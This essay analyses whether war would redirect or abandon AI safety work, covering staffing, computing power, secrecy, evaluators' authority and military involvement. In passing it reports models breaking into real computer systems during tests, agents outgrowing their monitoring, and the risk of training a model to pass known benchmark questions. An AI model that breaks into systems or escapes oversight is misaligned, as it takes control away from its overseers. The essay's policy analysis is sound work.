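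The purely military reasons for avoiding civilian deaths also apply to only some of them. An armed force that wants to save missiles will pay to find out that a supposed naval building is a school. But if the building is a real arms depot next to a school, a missile that hits it at 10:45 on a school morning isn't wasted. Somebody has to persuade the commander to wait until the children have gone home, and in the opening hours of a war he may believe that waiting means losing the chance to destroy the depot.

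## How to tell redirected work from abandoned work

If a navy moves its last civilian-harm adviser to a team that checks its AI targeting aid for tampering, she still does safety work, but nobody counts the fishermen the navy kills any more. An official could truthfully report that the navy had kept every safety job, even though it had stopped protecting fishermen.

### A count of 1,000 researchers

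Suppose a country has 1,000 safety researchers, half working on reliability and security and half on everything else, from alignment theory to discrimination. War breaks out, and employers move 250 people from the second group to the first, which also gains 150 new hires.

| | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security | 500 | 900 |
| Everything else | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,150 |

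Total safety work has grown by 15%, but half of the second group's work has ended, so we can't tell from the total whether the war was good or bad for safety work.

The table doesn't even show whether anyone was redirected. Suppose instead that the 250 researchers leave to make AI models more capable, and defence contractors recruit 400 people who have never worked on safety. The table would look the same, although nobody had moved from one safety problem to another.

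The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes the new body's main role as "more or less the same", because it would still evaluate models and be the industry's main contact in government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, thought the change cut off work on harms to the public. Both accounts can be true, partly because the institute had done little of that work before. Oduro recalls that a planning workshop in November 2023 proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

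### Four questions

Following the work itself gives a better test than counting jobs:

1. Do the people go to another safety problem, to capabilities work, or out of the field?
2. Where do their money and computing power go?
3. Do they still publish their results?
4. Can an evaluator still stop a deployment?

Whether safety work was redirected or abandoned depends on where its people and resources went. If the work continues, publication affects whether outsiders benefit from it, and the power to stop a deployment affects whether anyone has to act on its findings.

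The US government's AI testing centre hasn't abandoned its testing, but outsiders now learn much less from it. The centre went on testing models internally after officials halted its public reports, according to Hindustan Times. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

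AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports the more hopeful view that working closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If so, the centre might gain influence over deployments while the public learned less about its findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

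### Who could make the move

The count leaves out the time researchers need to learn a new subject. Someone who traces signals inside a language model could look for backdoors with many of the same tools. An economist who tests whether a model discriminates against loan applicants knows statistics, which weapons testers need, but probably knows nothing about radar. Suppose the 250 transfers and 150 recruits are half as productive as experienced staff in their first year. The country then gets the work of 950 experienced researchers (500 + 200 + 250), so its output falls by 5% while its headcount rises by 15%. If the war lasts only a few months, the newcomers may not catch up before it ends.

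Security clearances would reduce the transfer further. The United States generally grants them only to citizens. If 100 of the 250 researchers were foreign nationals, only 150 could take classified jobs, and the other 100 might stay where they were, move to capabilities work or leave the country. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that as autonomous weapons become more important, governments will be tempted to restrict civilian researchers through visas and clearances. The paper calls such limits harmful, and also futile because open code and trained people spread quickly. It considers it more feasible to protect the trained weapons models and their data.

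Excluding people from one secret project can also push them toward another. In 1940 Britain kept the physicist Otto Frisch out of its radar work because he was officially an enemy alien. He and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, used the time to calculate that an atomic bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235.

Some researchers would refuse to move. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Testing a targeting aid falls somewhere between these. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a different survey, in which AI professionals were not opposed by default to working with the Pentagon, and the chance to do non-combat work strongly motivated those who viewed it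 negatively. Talk of foreign adversaries didn't appear to make people more willing. But both surveys are more than five years old, and an actual invasion of Taiwan might change more minds than talk of adversaries did.

Reluctance doesn't always lead to refusal, either. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a writer at OpenAI, speaking for himself, says he would rather AI companies work on science, healthcare and education before weapons or spying. If somebody has to do that work, he would prefer that another company do it. People with such doubts might stay in their jobs and accept the military contracts. If they left, the teams testing the targeting aid would probably lose the people most likely to ask about the fishermen.

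### Money and chips

Safety researchers can keep their jobs but lose the computing power they need to do them. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 chips and gives 1,000 of them to safety research. War stops deliveries of new chips from Taiwan, and the company commits 4,000 of its chips to military customers. If it cuts all other uses in proportion, safety research keeps 600 chips. With 15% more safety researchers, each would have about half as much computing power as before (0.60 ÷ 1.15 = 0.52). If the company instead spared its next training run from the cuts, safety research could lose nearly all its chips.

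A chip shortage would hurt some kinds of work much more than others. A mathematician studying incentives needs few chips, and a trial of the targeting aid with a tired crew mainly needs a ship and a crew. Interpretability research on the largest models may need thousands of experiments on chips that the military also wants, so it could stall even if officials wanted it to continue. This would look like redirection on paper because the researchers would still have safety jobs, but much of their work would have stopped.

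### What secrecy does to spillover

Redirected work can still help people outside the military. A method for finding backdoors in a targeting aid might also protect a hospital's diagnostic system, provided the hospital knows about the method. Reliability engineering spread similarly from military electronics to civilian industry after the Korean War.

The White House's framework for testing advanced AI models shows how secrecy limits who benefits. Officials briefed a small group of companies on 4 August 2026, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Allies didn't know whether they would qualify for early access to models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer for reviews they know too little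 about. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics also warned that the government might be choosing who gets a head start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

A Semafor column contrasts this secrecy with drug approval and car safety, where the public can see the tests. The columnist suspects the government has little to hide because it hasn't yet worked out how to test these models. If he is right, publishing the framework would at least reveal that. Keeping the cyber benchmarks classified, as the June order requires, is easier to justify, because a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them.

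Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a secret project to build artificial general intelligence would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the system was trustworthy. It estimates that more openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw and each reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing it. Thirty reviewers would have about a 45% chance of catching it (1 − 0.98^30), and 300 would have a 99.8% chance. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

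As a compromise, the essay proposes letting outside scientists study the models and criticise the safety case without giving anyone the weights. The author used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In a shooting war, though, an enemy might be able to use a published weakness within days.

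Some defence-funded research is open. DARPA requires CLARA's teams to release their software as open source. In 1985, during the Cold War, President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 made it American policy to keep the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The directive still allows the government to classify research, and it wouldn't cover the results of a trial of the targeting aid under Chinese jamming. A wartime government could therefore publish general methods while keeping the weaknesses of particular systems secret.

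Many researchers might accept that division. In the 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers, 84% thought that a high-level description of methods must always be shared, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. 59% supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication.

Some secret results also come out after a war. Scientists at MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar during the Second World War, then explained much of what they had learned in a 28-volume series that began appearing in 1947. Radar engineers could use those volumes for years, but a fix for one version of a language model might be useless by the time the government released it.

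### The power to stop a deployment

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it didn't meet the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. So internal evaluations can still stop a release. But OpenAI was deciding about its own product, and no military was waiting to use it. A government at war might demand the model anyway. The Pentagon had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

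Outside evaluators are in a weaker position. Under the voluntary accord that Trump and several technology companies reached that month, companies are to hire outsiders to assess their safeguards, and a committee of each company's board is to make sure problems are addressed. But AP points out that AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access or do without them. Evaluators therefore have a reason to hold back objections that could lose them the contract.

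What happens after evaluators object to a system would be a useful measure of their power. If they objected to 20 systems and the navy fielded 18 of them unchanged, they would have little power in practice. The number of deployments they stop would be a poor measure, because stopping none in a year could mean either that they were powerless or that every system was good enough.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

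Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large transfer of staff after a shock unrelated to war. In early April, the company's security team concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, and its use of autonomous agents had outgrown the old ways of monitoring them. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. The transfer came before several of the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests, although the company disclosed it afterwards, on 31 August.

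The 150 engineers came from product work, so their transfer added to safety work rather than redirecting it. The effort also took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of that other work was safety research, which would have to be counted as a loss.

The company also used its power to stop work when it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month that spring. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them. But human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The security effort missed another weakness, the tests run by outside companies, where the break-ins disclosed in July happened. Moving 150 people doesn't guarantee that they will work on the weakness that matters most.

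Such a transfer would be harder to reverse in a war. Anthropic gave each team strict criteria for returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. A navy can't decide when its war ends, and by then a civilian-harm evaluator's old job might no longer exist. Anthropic could also make its customers wait for new features, whereas a fleet under attack would want new functions and better security at the same time. Anthropic's engineers could also change jobs without waiting for government clearance.

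### Whether military involvement helps

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether to seek military support. Supporters note that armed forces have far more discretionary money than anyone else and could increase funding for safety research tenfold. They also think that military concern would make the risk of losing control of AI look more respectable, and might make officers more careful about their own projects. They believe support from a few well-funded Pentagon offices would be enough. But the number of experienced researchers couldn't grow tenfold during a war, even if funding did.

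Opponents worry that a badly presented case could turn officials against the subject permanently. They also fear a large, expensive programme that achieves little but rewards its managers for appearing successful. Some object to the goal itself, as critics of AICRAFT did, because an AI system that obeys an army could be as frightening as one that obeys nobody. A common reply is that even a hostile group shares some values with other people, while a system with arbitrary goals might share none. This reply is stronger for systems that could escape human control than for a targeting aid, which could do plenty of harm by working as ordered.

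Khlaaf and West warn that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so weak standards can spread to civilian use as well as good methods. If the Pentagon accepted a model on thin evidence, a hospital or power company might feel justified in doing the same. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed making the Pentagon lead safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local governments. Under that plan, military judgments about risk could directly affect the software used in a county benefits office.

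Researchers could also work with governments on limiting military AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that diplomats need technical help to define dangerous systems and check that rivals keep their agreements. Nuclear inspectors could distinguish two missiles that looked the same by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for an AI model, and interpretability research can't yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

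Such a test would have to be open enough for China to check it, so a wartime programme that kept its methods secret couldn't fully replace this research. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for formal arms control and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information to build trust. Those steps would be hard to take during a war over Taiwan, but researchers could keep working on the test so that negotiators could use it when the fighting stopped.
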